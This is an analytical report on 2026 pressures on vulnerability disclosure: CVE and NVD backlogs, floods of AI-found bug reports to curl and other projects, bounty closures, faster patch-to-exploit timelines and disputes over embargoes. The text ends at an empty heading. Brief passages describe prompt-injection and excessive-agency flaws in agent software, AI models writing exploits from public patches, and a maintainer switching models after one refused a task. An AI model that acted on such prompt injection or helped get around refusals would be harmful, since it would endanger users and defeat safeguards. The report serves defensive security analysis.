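The NVD's backlog of CVE records awaiting analysis began in early 2024. According to NIST (2026), CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog remained. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

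On 15 April 2026, NIST limited this work to the priority groups described earlier, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It still lists all other CVEs but does not schedule them for analysis. NIST also moved backlogged records published before 1 March 2026 into this unscheduled group, and that reclassification removed much of the backlog. Known exploited flaws were never part of the backlog, because NIST had always analysed them first.

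NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CVE's issuer has supplied one. It now rechecks a changed record only if it learns that the change materially affects its analysis. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, but they have to know about the flaw first.

A return to full coverage looks unlikely without much more automation. By mid-November, the 2026 total had passed 100,000 CVEs, more than twice NIST's 2025 output (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In August, NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

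The new rules may have moved some of the work to GitHub. Its curators spend a significant share of their time correcting incomplete or inaccurate data from other sources. If an NVD record arrives without a product list, a curator may have to identify the package from the description. GitHub hasn't singled out the NVD as a cause of its delays, though, and many issuers supply the details themselves. The huntr CVE numbers missing from the NVD are a separate problem from this backlog.

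Inaccurate dates make these delays harder to measure. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Until then, a study that uses those dates could report a delay that never happened or miss a real one. Segal and colleagues found a similar problem in GitHub's older data and excluded about 3,500 advisories with a review date before their publication date.

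### Three to four weeks for a CVE number

Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program that copies files to and from cloud storage. He wrote in late August that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now took three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He releases fixes without waiting for the number and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes.

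Other maintainers had noticed delays by June. Mehrtens (2026), in *Publishing security fixes without CVE numbers*, wrote that OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, used to receive CVE numbers from GitHub in about two business days but had now been waiting for more than a week. Brabandt (2026), in *How to request CVE numbers?*, reported waits of up to three weeks. In the same discussion, Bull (2026) wrote that GitHub staff had told him May was their busiest month ever and that they were working through a backlog.

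People are more likely to post about a long wait than a short one, so these accounts may overstate the typical delay. But GitHub's own figures also point to a long queue. It received almost 4,000 CVE requests in May 2026, while it published 2,903 CVE records in all of 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. At May's rate of about 130 requests a day, an average wait of three to four weeks would mean roughly 2,700 to 3,600 requests in the queue.

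Craig-Wood's figure is the best guide to the wait at the start of autumn, but it comes from one project. Demand was still high on 30 November, when Evans (2026) wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using the private reporting form at record scale. GitHub had also been automating parts of its work and training new staff, so the wait by then could have been shorter or longer than four weeks.

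Maintainers who want a CVE number before they publish have to delay the warning, and sometimes the fix. Mehrtens wrote that getting CVE numbers was delaying OpenWrt's security fixes by days or weeks, and proposed releasing the fixes without them. This gets fixes to users sooner, but those who rely on CVE-based alerts may not learn until later that they need them.

Asking another issuer for a number doesn't always help. Mehrtens once asked MITRE directly and got no answer in two weeks. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, issues its own numbers. Its total rose from three in 2025 to almost 150 by about the end of October 2026, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October because a surge of AI-generated reports was burning out its volunteers. A request made on the first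 day of the pause would have waited at least 19 days, close to the delay at GitHub.

### How credit adds to the queue

Credit for a CVE can help a reporter's career, so reporters have a reason to press maintainers to request one even for a minor flaw, although GitHub's *Why you shouldn’t fear requesting a CVE for your open source project* (2022) lists the idea that a CVE is a trophy for the finder as a misconception. Asking takes the reporter almost no effort, but someone at GitHub has to check the request.

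In a 2022 article, GitHub encouraged maintainers to request numbers even for low-severity flaws. That was reasonable when an answer took two or three days, and minor flaws still deserve a public record. But with thousands of requests waiting, a request for a minor flaw can delay the number for a serious one unless GitHub sorts the queue by risk. GitHub now asks people to request a number only if they intend to publish the flaw, because other requests take time away from advisories that are close to release.

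The rules also turn one investigation into several requests. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) shows that GitHub rejected a number because the advisory covered more than one flaw. GitHub told the project to split the advisory and request a number for each flaw that developers could fix separately. Separate numbers help users whose version fixes one flaw but not another. They also give the reporter more credits and GitHub more requests to check.

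Holt (2026), who works on the operating system MidnightBSD, wrote that his project had recently submitted 13 requests for one package manager. A careful search of neglected code could easily produce that many, and nothing in his message suggests that anyone was seeking credit.

GitHub assigned numbers to 91% to 94% of requests throughout the surge, so reporters who want credit don't seem to be filling the queue with false claims. They may be adding many small but real flaws that maintainers would otherwise have fixed without requesting a number. How much of the growth this explains is unclear, because better AI tools were also finding more flaws of every kind.

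### Records with no field for the model

An advisory can be complete and have a CVE number but still not explain how an attack on agent software works. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295. The most common CWE types were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and the unsafe loading of stored data (22). They found no new type of coding error specific to language models.

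That result depends partly on how advisories get their labels. The person writing an advisory chooses from the existing CWE catalogue, so an unfamiliar flaw will usually get the closest familiar label. CWE has an entry for untrusted text that reaches a model's prompt, CWE-1427, but it was not among the ten most common types in the study.

The advisories listed the package, affected versions, severity and fix, but had no field showing whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out what each one did. They judged that 84 were built around language models, 16 were often used with them and 33 had little to do with them. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

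Two of the researchers then labeled 100 randomly chosen advisories from the first two groups, using a list of AI application risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. Thirty-seven of the advisories received multiple labels.

- Supply-chain risk, which comes from models, data, tools or packages that someone else supplies, appeared in 44.
- Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, appeared in 20.
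- Prompt injection appeared in 18, and 10 of these also involved excessive agency.

The supply-chain figure is the hardest to interpret. GitHub's reviewed advisories concern packages that other people install, so the label could apply to nearly all of them. The two researchers mostly agreed when they coded the advisories separately, but that shows only that they applied the label consistently. With a sample of 100, the other two percentages could each be off by about six points, so prompt injection may have been more common than excessive agency.

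### What "code injection" leaves out

One of the advisories, labeled CWE-94 (code injection), concerns spacy-llm, a Python package that adds language models to a text-processing library. The package builds prompts from templates, which are texts with gaps for a program to fill in. Some template systems also run code contained in the template, so an attacker who can change the template may be able to run code on the server.

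The label correctly identifies the programming error, but users also need to know who can supply a template. The flaw may pose little danger if only the developer can, but a stranger could take over the server if an application accepts templates from website visitors.

Shifat and colleagues use this advisory to illustrate attacks that work through prompts and model-generated text. But a program normally fills in a template before sending it to the model, so the malicious code could run without the model producing anything. In another advisory from the study, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, the attack does depend on the model's response, because the attacker's prompt influences what the model sends to a tool, and the tool passes it on for execution.

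A box marked "AI involved" would be ticked for both flaws, so it wouldn't show users this difference. Records would be more useful if they listed which text the attacker must control, whether the model has to act on it, and which tool then carries out the action. Users could check those details against their own setup, and researchers could identify the model-dependent flaws that earlier work found harder to repair.

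### How the keyword search shaped the results

Of the 295 advisories, 35 were for packages that had little to do with language models. The researchers left these out of the sample of 100 but included them in the CWE counts. The search could also miss relevant advisories, such as one that describes a path traversal flaw in an agent tool but mentions only files and folders.

The advisories the search missed probably describe mostly ordinary flaws, because it is hard to explain a prompt injection without mentioning a model or an AI product. The search may therefore have overstated prompt injection's share of published advisories. But companies sometimes treat prompt injection as expected behaviour or fix it without an advisory, and no keyword search would find those cases.

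Collecting every advisory for each package on a list of agent packages would avoid much of the keyword problem, though someone would have to keep the list current. The sample also ended in January 2026, just as OpenClaw began publishing advisories in large numbers. Few of those advisories concerned the text OpenClaw's model reads, so prompt injection could make up a much smaller share of a 2026 sample collected the same way.

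## More accurate reports, fuller queues and closed bounties, March to December 2026

The flaws that filled GitHub's and NIST's queues in 2026 had usually reached a project's maintainers first. Until early that year, maintainers complained mainly about false reports. From about March, people using AI tools found real flaws in large numbers, and maintainers ran short of time to check them, fix them and write them up. In April, Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same change as curl, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had received few reports had less reason to answer.

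### curl's queue after the bounty

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January, but they soon arrived faster than before.

| Period | Reports to curl |
|---|---|
| 2024 | One every four days |
| 2025 | One every two days |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours |
| July 2026 | Form closed |
| First week of August 2026 | Seven in the week |
| Week before 24 October 2026 | About ten a day |

The 2026 figures come from Stenberg's newsletters of 18 April, 8 August and 24 October. The October newsletter describes an unusually bad week, so it doesn't represent the whole autumn.

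curl closed its form in July to give the maintainers a rest, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. He feared a rush when it reopened on 3 August, but only one of the seven reports that week described a real flaw, and the next week was also quiet. Some reporters may have lost interest or moved on to other projects. The lull didn't last. By 9 October, curl had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project, as Stenberg noted in that day's newsletter.

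The mix of reports also changed, as the next table shows. Its last column covers a scan by OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic that curl joined in the autumn. The 2026 column combines the confirmed rate from April with a later average for ordinary bugs, and "neither" is the remainder.

| Result | 2019 to October 2024 | 2026 | Anthropic's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% | 11% |
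| Ordinary bug | 19% | About 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | About 41% | 9% |

About 35% of the older reports described something worth fixing, according to Stenberg's figures, compared with almost 60% in 2026. The confirmed rate doesn't show this improvement because it is nearly the same in the first two columns.

Anthropic's scan, which produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, shows the same pattern more strongly. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. The last one was backwards, because the proposed change would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. The team might have confirmed a few more earlier in the year, before it raised its standard for low-severity flaws.

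Other scans gave similar results. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the curl team agreed with one. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits reported 22 issues after a week's work, probably with OpenAI's models. The team had confirmed one of them by Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June. Together, the three scans produced 72 findings, seven of them confirmed vulnerabilities. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI is good at finding bugs but weak at understanding whether they matter for security.

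Skilled people can supply that judgement. AISLE, the company that found many of OpenClaw's early flaws, spent about a year examining curl with its AI tools. This led to 35 CVE numbers, more than anyone else has found in curl, and AISLE's staff also wrote dozens of changes to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the team who backed up the tools' findings. He doesn't say how many of AISLE's reports curl rejected, so its confirmed rate can't be compared with the others.

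### rclone and Directus

rclone, the file-copying program whose maintainer waited weeks for CVE numbers, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years. It then received more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026, according to a comment by Craig-Wood that Willison (2026) quotes. About 75% contained something that needed attention. That is roughly 30 reports, so rclone received more useful reports in a month than it had received reports of any kind in a decade. Craig-Wood used AI to help check them and draft fixes, and they still took up a huge amount of his time.

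Directus, which makes software for managing databases, had a worse experience. Van Zanten (2026), in *AI is straining vulnerability disclosure for maintainers*, reports that the company received 230 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 in all of 2025. It published advisories for 11 of them, or 5%, down from 36% in 2025.

These figures show a fall only in the share of reports that were valid, although Van Zanten, the company's co-founder, introduces them by saying that the number fell sharply. Directus published 14 advisories in 2025 and 11 in half of 2026, so it was on course to publish more in 2026. Van Zanten also writes that the company accepted substantially more outside findings than in earlier years. Directus publishes an advisory only after the patch, so the 2026 count may leave out some findings that were still waiting for a fix.

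Duplicates explain much of the low share. Directus closed no reports as duplicates between January 2022 and February 2026, then closed about 40% of new reports as duplicates. If 40% of all 230 reports were duplicates, the company published about 8% of the rest.

The three projects also measure different things. A report that rclone classes as one that "needs looking at" might be an ordinary bug by curl's standards and never appear in Directus's count of advisories. The figures show that reports rose sharply at all three, but not whose reporters were more accurate.

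### Why accurate reports can take longer

A real flaw takes a maintainer more work than a false report, which the maintainer can close after finding that the function it names doesn't exist. In May, Stenberg described spending almost all his days verifying claims, judging their importance, writing patches, working out when each bug first appeared, and writing advisories. He also had to discuss each flaw with the reporter and the rest of the team. In his October slides, he wrote that each issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

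In an example with invented times, a wrong report takes two hours, an ordinary bug six and a vulnerability 20, including the fix and the advisory. A queue of 100 reports with five vulnerabilities and 15 ordinary bugs would take 350 hours. With curl's 2026 mix, taken here as 15 vulnerabilities and 43 ordinary bugs, 100 reports would take 642 hours. The team would spend about 43 hours per vulnerability instead of 70, but much more time overall. If the number of reports also doubled, the total would be 1,284 hours.

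Ordinary bugs are awkward to handle because a reporter who describes the code correctly may still be wrong about the danger, so someone has to decide whether an attacker could reach the bug. Many AI findings sent to curl depend on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The curl team can't ignore every minor flaw, because a reporter can appeal and another issuer may assign the CVE number.

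curl's first such appeal, the one that reached MITRE in February, took months to settle. It concerned a mistake in how curl checked website certificates, and the team thought the conditions for an attack too unlikely to deserve a CVE number. MITRE contacted curl in February and asked for its reasoning again in May and June. It sided with curl on 24 June, 134 days after the appeal reached the project, as Stenberg recounts on the blog page that opens with *Scrutinize our assessments*. The code needed no further work during that time.

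Duplicates also take longer to handle when they are well written. Two people can run similar tools on the same code and send detailed reports that describe one flaw in different words. A maintainer has to understand both reports before closing either. Reporters can't check for duplicates while the first report is private, although some duplicates at Directus concerned flaws it had already fixed and published.

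Partly to share this work, curl has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that each report will take as much work as before, but he hopes more people will help. Reporters can also see what others have already sent.

Teams also cannot safely stop reading reports. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher reported a high-severity flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though only under very unusual conditions. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The report included a complete test environment. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

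### What 120,918 public bug reports show

Most of the evidence so far comes from maintainers who chose to write about their queues. The November 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is broader, but it covers public bug reports, few of which concern security. The researchers randomly chose 100 popular GitHub projects with moderate numbers of issues, added the Linux kernel, and collected reports from January 2024 to September 2026.

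A language model read each report and its discussion for evidence of AI use. It separated bugs found by AI from bugs found by a person who then used AI to investigate or describe them. A second model repeated the labelling, and three reviewers settled disagreements. If a reporter used AI but left no sign of it, the method can't detect this and counts the report as having no known AI involvement.

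The researchers found AI involvement in 3,000 reports. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. Stenberg thinks nearly every security report to curl now involves AI, so either public bug reporters use it much less or many of them don't mention it, and probably both.

Reports that involved AI were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but maintainers were no more likely to confirm them. The odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high when AI helped to reproduce the bug, after adjusting for other features of the report. Help with writing made no clear difference, so a well-organised report is weak evidence that the bug is real.

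Maintainers also treated the two kinds of AI report differently. The researchers counted actions in the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test or suggesting a fix. Reports without known AI use received an average of two.

| How AI was involved | Reports | Actions compared with similar reports |
|---|---|---|
| A person found the bug and AI helped | 2,508 | 0.46 more |
| AI found the bug | 396 | 0.93 fewer |

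Fewer than 20% of the AI-found bugs received a reply from a maintainer in that time. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to pursue a theoretical bug that hasn't affected anyone. Ignoring a security flaw is much riskier than ignoring an ordinary bug, because an attacker may find it too.

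AI-written demonstrations also need checking. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of other demonstrations. The study identified only 34 AI-written demonstrations, eight of which were rejected, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then tried their own advice. They sent projects 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. They reran every demonstration on the latest version, checked that they were using the software correctly, and made a person responsible for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs (70%), rejected two, and had not decided on the other 14. In the full collection, 26% were confirmed. Some of the difference may come from fuzzing, which produces an input that triggers the bug and had a high confirmation rate even without these precautions.

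Maintainers have also started using AI. They used it in 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 6.9% in August 2026, mostly to examine code or suggest fixes. Five projects accounted for almost two-thirds of these replies in 2026, so most maintainers in the study were still doing this work without visible help from AI.

### Programmes that closed or set limits

Bounty programmes changed their rules during the same period. The Apache Software Foundation stopped accepting reports through huntr, saying that their number had risen sharply and their quality had plummeted. Most reports Apache received through any channel involved AI, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. huntr also lacked a good way for Apache's software to manage its reports. Reporters can still send the same findings through Apache's own channel, which pays no bounties.

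Apache suggested that the increase might be partly due to other bounty programmes closing. If so, closing a programme protects its own staff but sends some of the reports elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many reporters move when a programme closes.

huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software on 30 June and said that a major reason was to relieve maintainers of triage. It now runs contests in which people attack AI agents that huntr controls. Each contest has set objectives, and a competitor's place on the leaderboard determines the cash prize. huntr can judge an attack without asking a volunteer to reproduce it. Reporters kept their old points, and the separate bounty for flaws in model files stayed open.

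The contests reward different work, because someone can win by hijacking huntr's test agent without finding anything that LangChain or another project can fix. huntr also said it would keep any open-source reports still unprocessed on 31 July private and pay nothing for them. Maintainers could view their reports until the end of August, but a maintainer who had never answered huntr was unlikely to look.

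Apple kept its bounty but limited how many reports one researcher can have open. According to TechSpot, it introduced the limit because of a flood of AI-generated claims. Researchers who reach it must wait 30 days before filing again, though they can ask for a higher quota. Bynario, a seven-person security team that had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before, found more than 50 in three weeks with ChatGPT's help. The limit initially blocked the team when it tried to send five of them, including one worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple later contacted the team.

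Google went further on 1 October and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports sent earlier remain eligible. Google directs people to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

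Google's complaint doesn't necessarily contradict Stenberg's view that false reports are no longer a serious problem. About 85% of curl's reports in 2026 weren't confirmed vulnerabilities, yet Stenberg considered most of them high quality because many described real bugs. Google may be rejecting similar reports, or the money may be attracting worse ones. Google's statement doesn't give enough detail to tell.

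Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no reopening date. huntr told maintainers to move to other reporting systems, so its change looks permanent. curl and the OpenJS Foundation ended their pauses, but curl did not resume payments, and its policy is never to offer rewards.

### What each rule costs and whom it excludes

Producing a finding now costs far less than checking one. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or nine cents each. Checking them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding. Most intake rules are meant to shift some of the checking back to the reporter.

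| Rule | Who bears more of the cost | Valid reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Reporters, who search at their own expense | Careful work by people who need the money |
| Quota | Reporters, who must choose what to send | Later findings from productive teams |
| Minimum reputation | Newcomers, who must build a record elsewhere | First reports from capable people |
| Deposit | Reporters, who risk losing money | Disputed flaws and reports from people with little money |
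| Proof of exploit | Reporters, who must demonstrate the attack | Real flaws that are hard to demonstrate |
| Supplied fix | Reporters, who must draft a repair | Flaws found by people who can't repair them |
| Paid maintainers | Users, companies or public funders | None directly |

Ending bounty payments did not keep curl's queue short. Not paying probably deters fewer reports from companies like AISLE, which gain publicity from their findings, than from independent researchers who live on bounties.

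A quota makes reporters send their most important findings first, which helps triage, but the rest wait while attackers can still look for the same flaws. If the limit were five reports followed by a 30-day wait, a team with 50 findings would need at least 270 days to send them all unless it received a higher quota. A quota that rises with each confirmed report would do less harm to a team like Bynario, though people could still evade it by opening several accounts.

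A minimum reputation requirement is a poor fit for curl because most of its reports come from people who have never reported to the project before, and many use pseudonyms. A score from another project could help identify experienced reporters, but it would be weak evidence that they understood curl.

How much a reporter can expect to lose on a deposit depends heavily on which reports qualify for a refund. With curl's 2026 mix of reports, someone who paid a $50 deposit would lose about $42 on average if the project gave refunds only for vulnerabilities, and about $21 if it also gave them for ordinary bugs. The second rule is fairer, but it gives people less reason to check whether a bug matters for security, which is the hardest judgement for AI tools.

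Among the rules aimed at reporters, asking for a demonstration seems to offer the most benefit for the effort it requires. Stenberg asks for a small program that triggers the flaw, because the maintainers need one anyway to test the fix. AI tools have also made such programs easier to produce. But projects should be careful about demanding proof of a complete attack. The high-severity flaw in curl would usually just crash the program, and turning it into an attack required detailed knowledge of the victim's system, so someone who could show only the crash would still have had something important to report.

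A proposed fix can save time even if it is incomplete. Stenberg writes in his guide for reporters that getting 80% of the way is still valuable, but he notes in his October slides that reports rarely include a fix. In Anthropic's scan, some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the repair. Requiring a fix would exclude users who notice a problem but can't program. A bonus for a good fix avoids this, and Google has moved toward that approach by continuing to pay for improvements while refusing vulnerability reports. Fixes also need review, and curl now limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality.

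These rules ration the time maintainers already have, whereas paying maintainers adds to it. At four hours per report, one report a day takes 1,460 hours a year, almost a full-time job. Ten a day would take about nine people. Stenberg would like more of the companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which would let the project hire developers.

During the July pause, customers with contracts kept full service while everyone else had to wait, which gave worried companies a reason to buy one. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that none did. A new customer came in mid-August, wanting security fixes for older versions of curl.

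## Faster exploits, faster patches and the dispute over secrecy, 2026

Maintainers who publish a fix also show attackers where the flaw was. In an open-source project, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix, and the changed lines usually point to the mistake. Users remain at risk until they install the new version. The risk can begin before the release, because many projects discuss and test code changes in public.

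AI tools have made it faster to turn a patch into an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw being fixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public at the time of each release. On a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, it produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so restricting the earlier model gave defenders little extra time.

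Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw signs of the same thing outside a laboratory. In his August 2026 account, relayed by Willison, probes reached his website about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. Public websites constantly receive automated probes, so the timing doesn't prove that someone was watching the code. But Madhavapeddy also showed that his own AI agents could find a flaw from a slight hint. When one model refused the task, he switched to another.

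### Attacks on Langflow and Flowise

Flowise is a visual tool for building agents, like Langflow. Servers that run either program often hold access keys for other services, which makes them attractive targets. The table shows three flaws with both a publication date and a date for the first known attack.

| Flaw | Made public | First known attack | Working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 15 September 2025 | 6 April 2026 | Version 3.0.6, September 2025 |
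| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Version 1.9.0, 14 April 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | 23 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | Version 1.9.1 |

The attack dates come from security companies. Two of the dates mark when companies' decoy servers first recorded an attempt, so earlier attacks elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

In March, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow before its CVE record was published. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) dates the advisory to the evening of 17 March. The security company Sysdig recorded attacks within 20 hours, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The CVE record followed on 20 March, as OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) shows, so a team that relied on CVE records would have learned of the flaw two days after the attacks began.

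Public sources then gave version 1.8.2 as the fix. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that attackers could still exploit that version. The maintainers corrected the advisory, but the working fix came out only on 14 April, according to the security vendor Penligent. For four weeks, the flaw was public and users had no safe version to install. Some who had upgraded to 1.8.2 probably thought they were protected.

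Flowise's users had far more time to patch. GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025) dates the advisory to 15 September 2025, and the project released a fix that month. SecurityWeek reports that the company VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw more than six months later. A repost on longform.social gives the date as 6 April 2026, 203 days after the advisory. Attackers may have had easier targets, or nobody may have looked at Flowise closely. The difficulty of writing an exploit probably doesn't explain such a long delay.

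A later Flowise flaw followed the usual course of coordinated disclosure. According to Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise Airtable_Agent Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the programme told Flowise about the flaw on 26 February and published its advisory 64 days later, when a fix was available.

The record for PraisonAI is less complete. *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) places the disclosure of one critical PraisonAI flaw, CVE-2026-61447, between 6 and 11 July 2026. It doesn't provide enough information for a timeline, because it gives no date for the original report or the patch and mentions no attack on the flaw.

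### What the US catalogue of exploited flaws shows

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA listed a Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025, 28 days after the flaw's CVE record appeared. Callahan is therefore wrong to write that the listing of another Langflow flaw on 7 July 2026 was the first for any AI agent platform.

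CISA listed the March flaw on 25 March 2026 and another on 21 May, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). July's entry was therefore at least the fourth for Langflow. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported another in August. By then, attackers had been interested in agent platforms for more than a year.

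NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) gives a deadline of 10 July for the July entry, three days after the listing. But the attacks had started on 25 June, so even an organisation that met the deadline could have been at risk for two weeks.

CISA's catalogue doesn't show attacks speeding up across all software. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

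The catalogue could miss a real change, though, because it records when CISA listed a flaw, not when attackers first used it. This measure gives five days for Langflow's March flaw, but the attacks began two days before the CVE record existed. If attackers started exploiting flaws a day after publication instead of a week, but CISA took as long as before to confirm the attacks, the median might barely change.

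Lbath and colleagues also cite estimates by the security company Mandiant that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. By 2025, the first observed attack came on average about seven days before the patch. Most of the fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

### Valsorda's case against special treatment

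Open-source maintainers are generally free to ignore suggestions and bug reports from strangers. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, taught new colleagues that security reports were an exception, because the reporter gave the project a rare insight and kept it private while the team prepared a fix. In return, he said, the team owed the reporter a prompt reply, updates and credit.

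In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that AI has removed both reasons for giving these reports special treatment. Maintainers can get much the same findings by running a model over their own code, so the insight is no longer scarce. Attackers can do the same, so keeping a report private protects users less. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and he thinks outsiders can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them. He recommends that maintainers spend their time on triage, quick fixes and prevention, and run AI checks automatically as the code changes.

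He came to this view reluctantly. A few days earlier, he had argued that curl's month without security reports went too far, because dropping a report felt wrong. By 23 June, he could no longer defend answering reports as the best use of a maintainer's time.

curl's own figures partly support him. Outside reports to curl in 2026 had a confirmed rate of 15 to 16%, not much better than the 11% in Anthropic's scan of the code. A maintainer choosing between an inbox and a scanner would have found similar proportions of real flaws in each.

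But outsiders can do some of the checking. By early November, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 findings that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them, compared with 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may differ in age and severity, so the review may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that maintainers would lose something by treating carefully checked reports like raw model output. Valsorda's exception for trusted reporters could cover much of this work, though capable newcomers would still face the same problem as under reputation scores.

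### What the mailing list said about embargoes

Maintainers had been arguing about embargoes on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, since April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, was tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such reports secret.

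His reasons were mostly practical. His teams had so many private reports that embargoes were being broken by accident before the people who distribute the software had enough warning. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. If the reports were public from the start, a much larger group could help.

Several of Stanley's colleagues preferred the existing system. They argued, among other things, that searching with AI is still slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the same flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. This is a good reply to the claim that AI-found flaws are already public, but it gets weaker as prices fall. It also holds better for obscure projects than for famous ones, because attackers have to choose where to spend their money.

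They also doubted that pasting a report into an AI service would leak it to other users. Some business contracts forbid the provider to train models on customers' text. New information also took about six months to reach a public model, longer than Stanley's 90-day limit on embargoes. Stanley wasn't sure every provider could keep a promise not to train on customers' text.

Bagnall (2026), writing about the file-sharing software Samba, gave what may be the best reason to keep some secrecy. If AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, it matters more that everyone receives the fix at the same time, and an embargo gives distributors time to prepare their own versions. He added that the right process depends on how people update. A workstation may install a new version of curl without its user noticing, while some engineers seem to work full-time on planning upgrades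 of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services.

This argument holds even if Valsorda is right that attackers can find the flaw themselves, because many more attackers can learn about it from a published fix than will search for it. But the argument supports a short embargo around the release, not months of secrecy while a report sits unread.

Bachmeyer (2026) replied to a participant who thought that public reports would only help attackers and pressure maintainers. He pointed out that keeping a flaw secret takes work, which can delay the patch. He also suggested that if a second person reports the same flaw, it is probably easy to find, and the project should consider dropping the embargo and fixing it faster.

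### The chance of rediscovery

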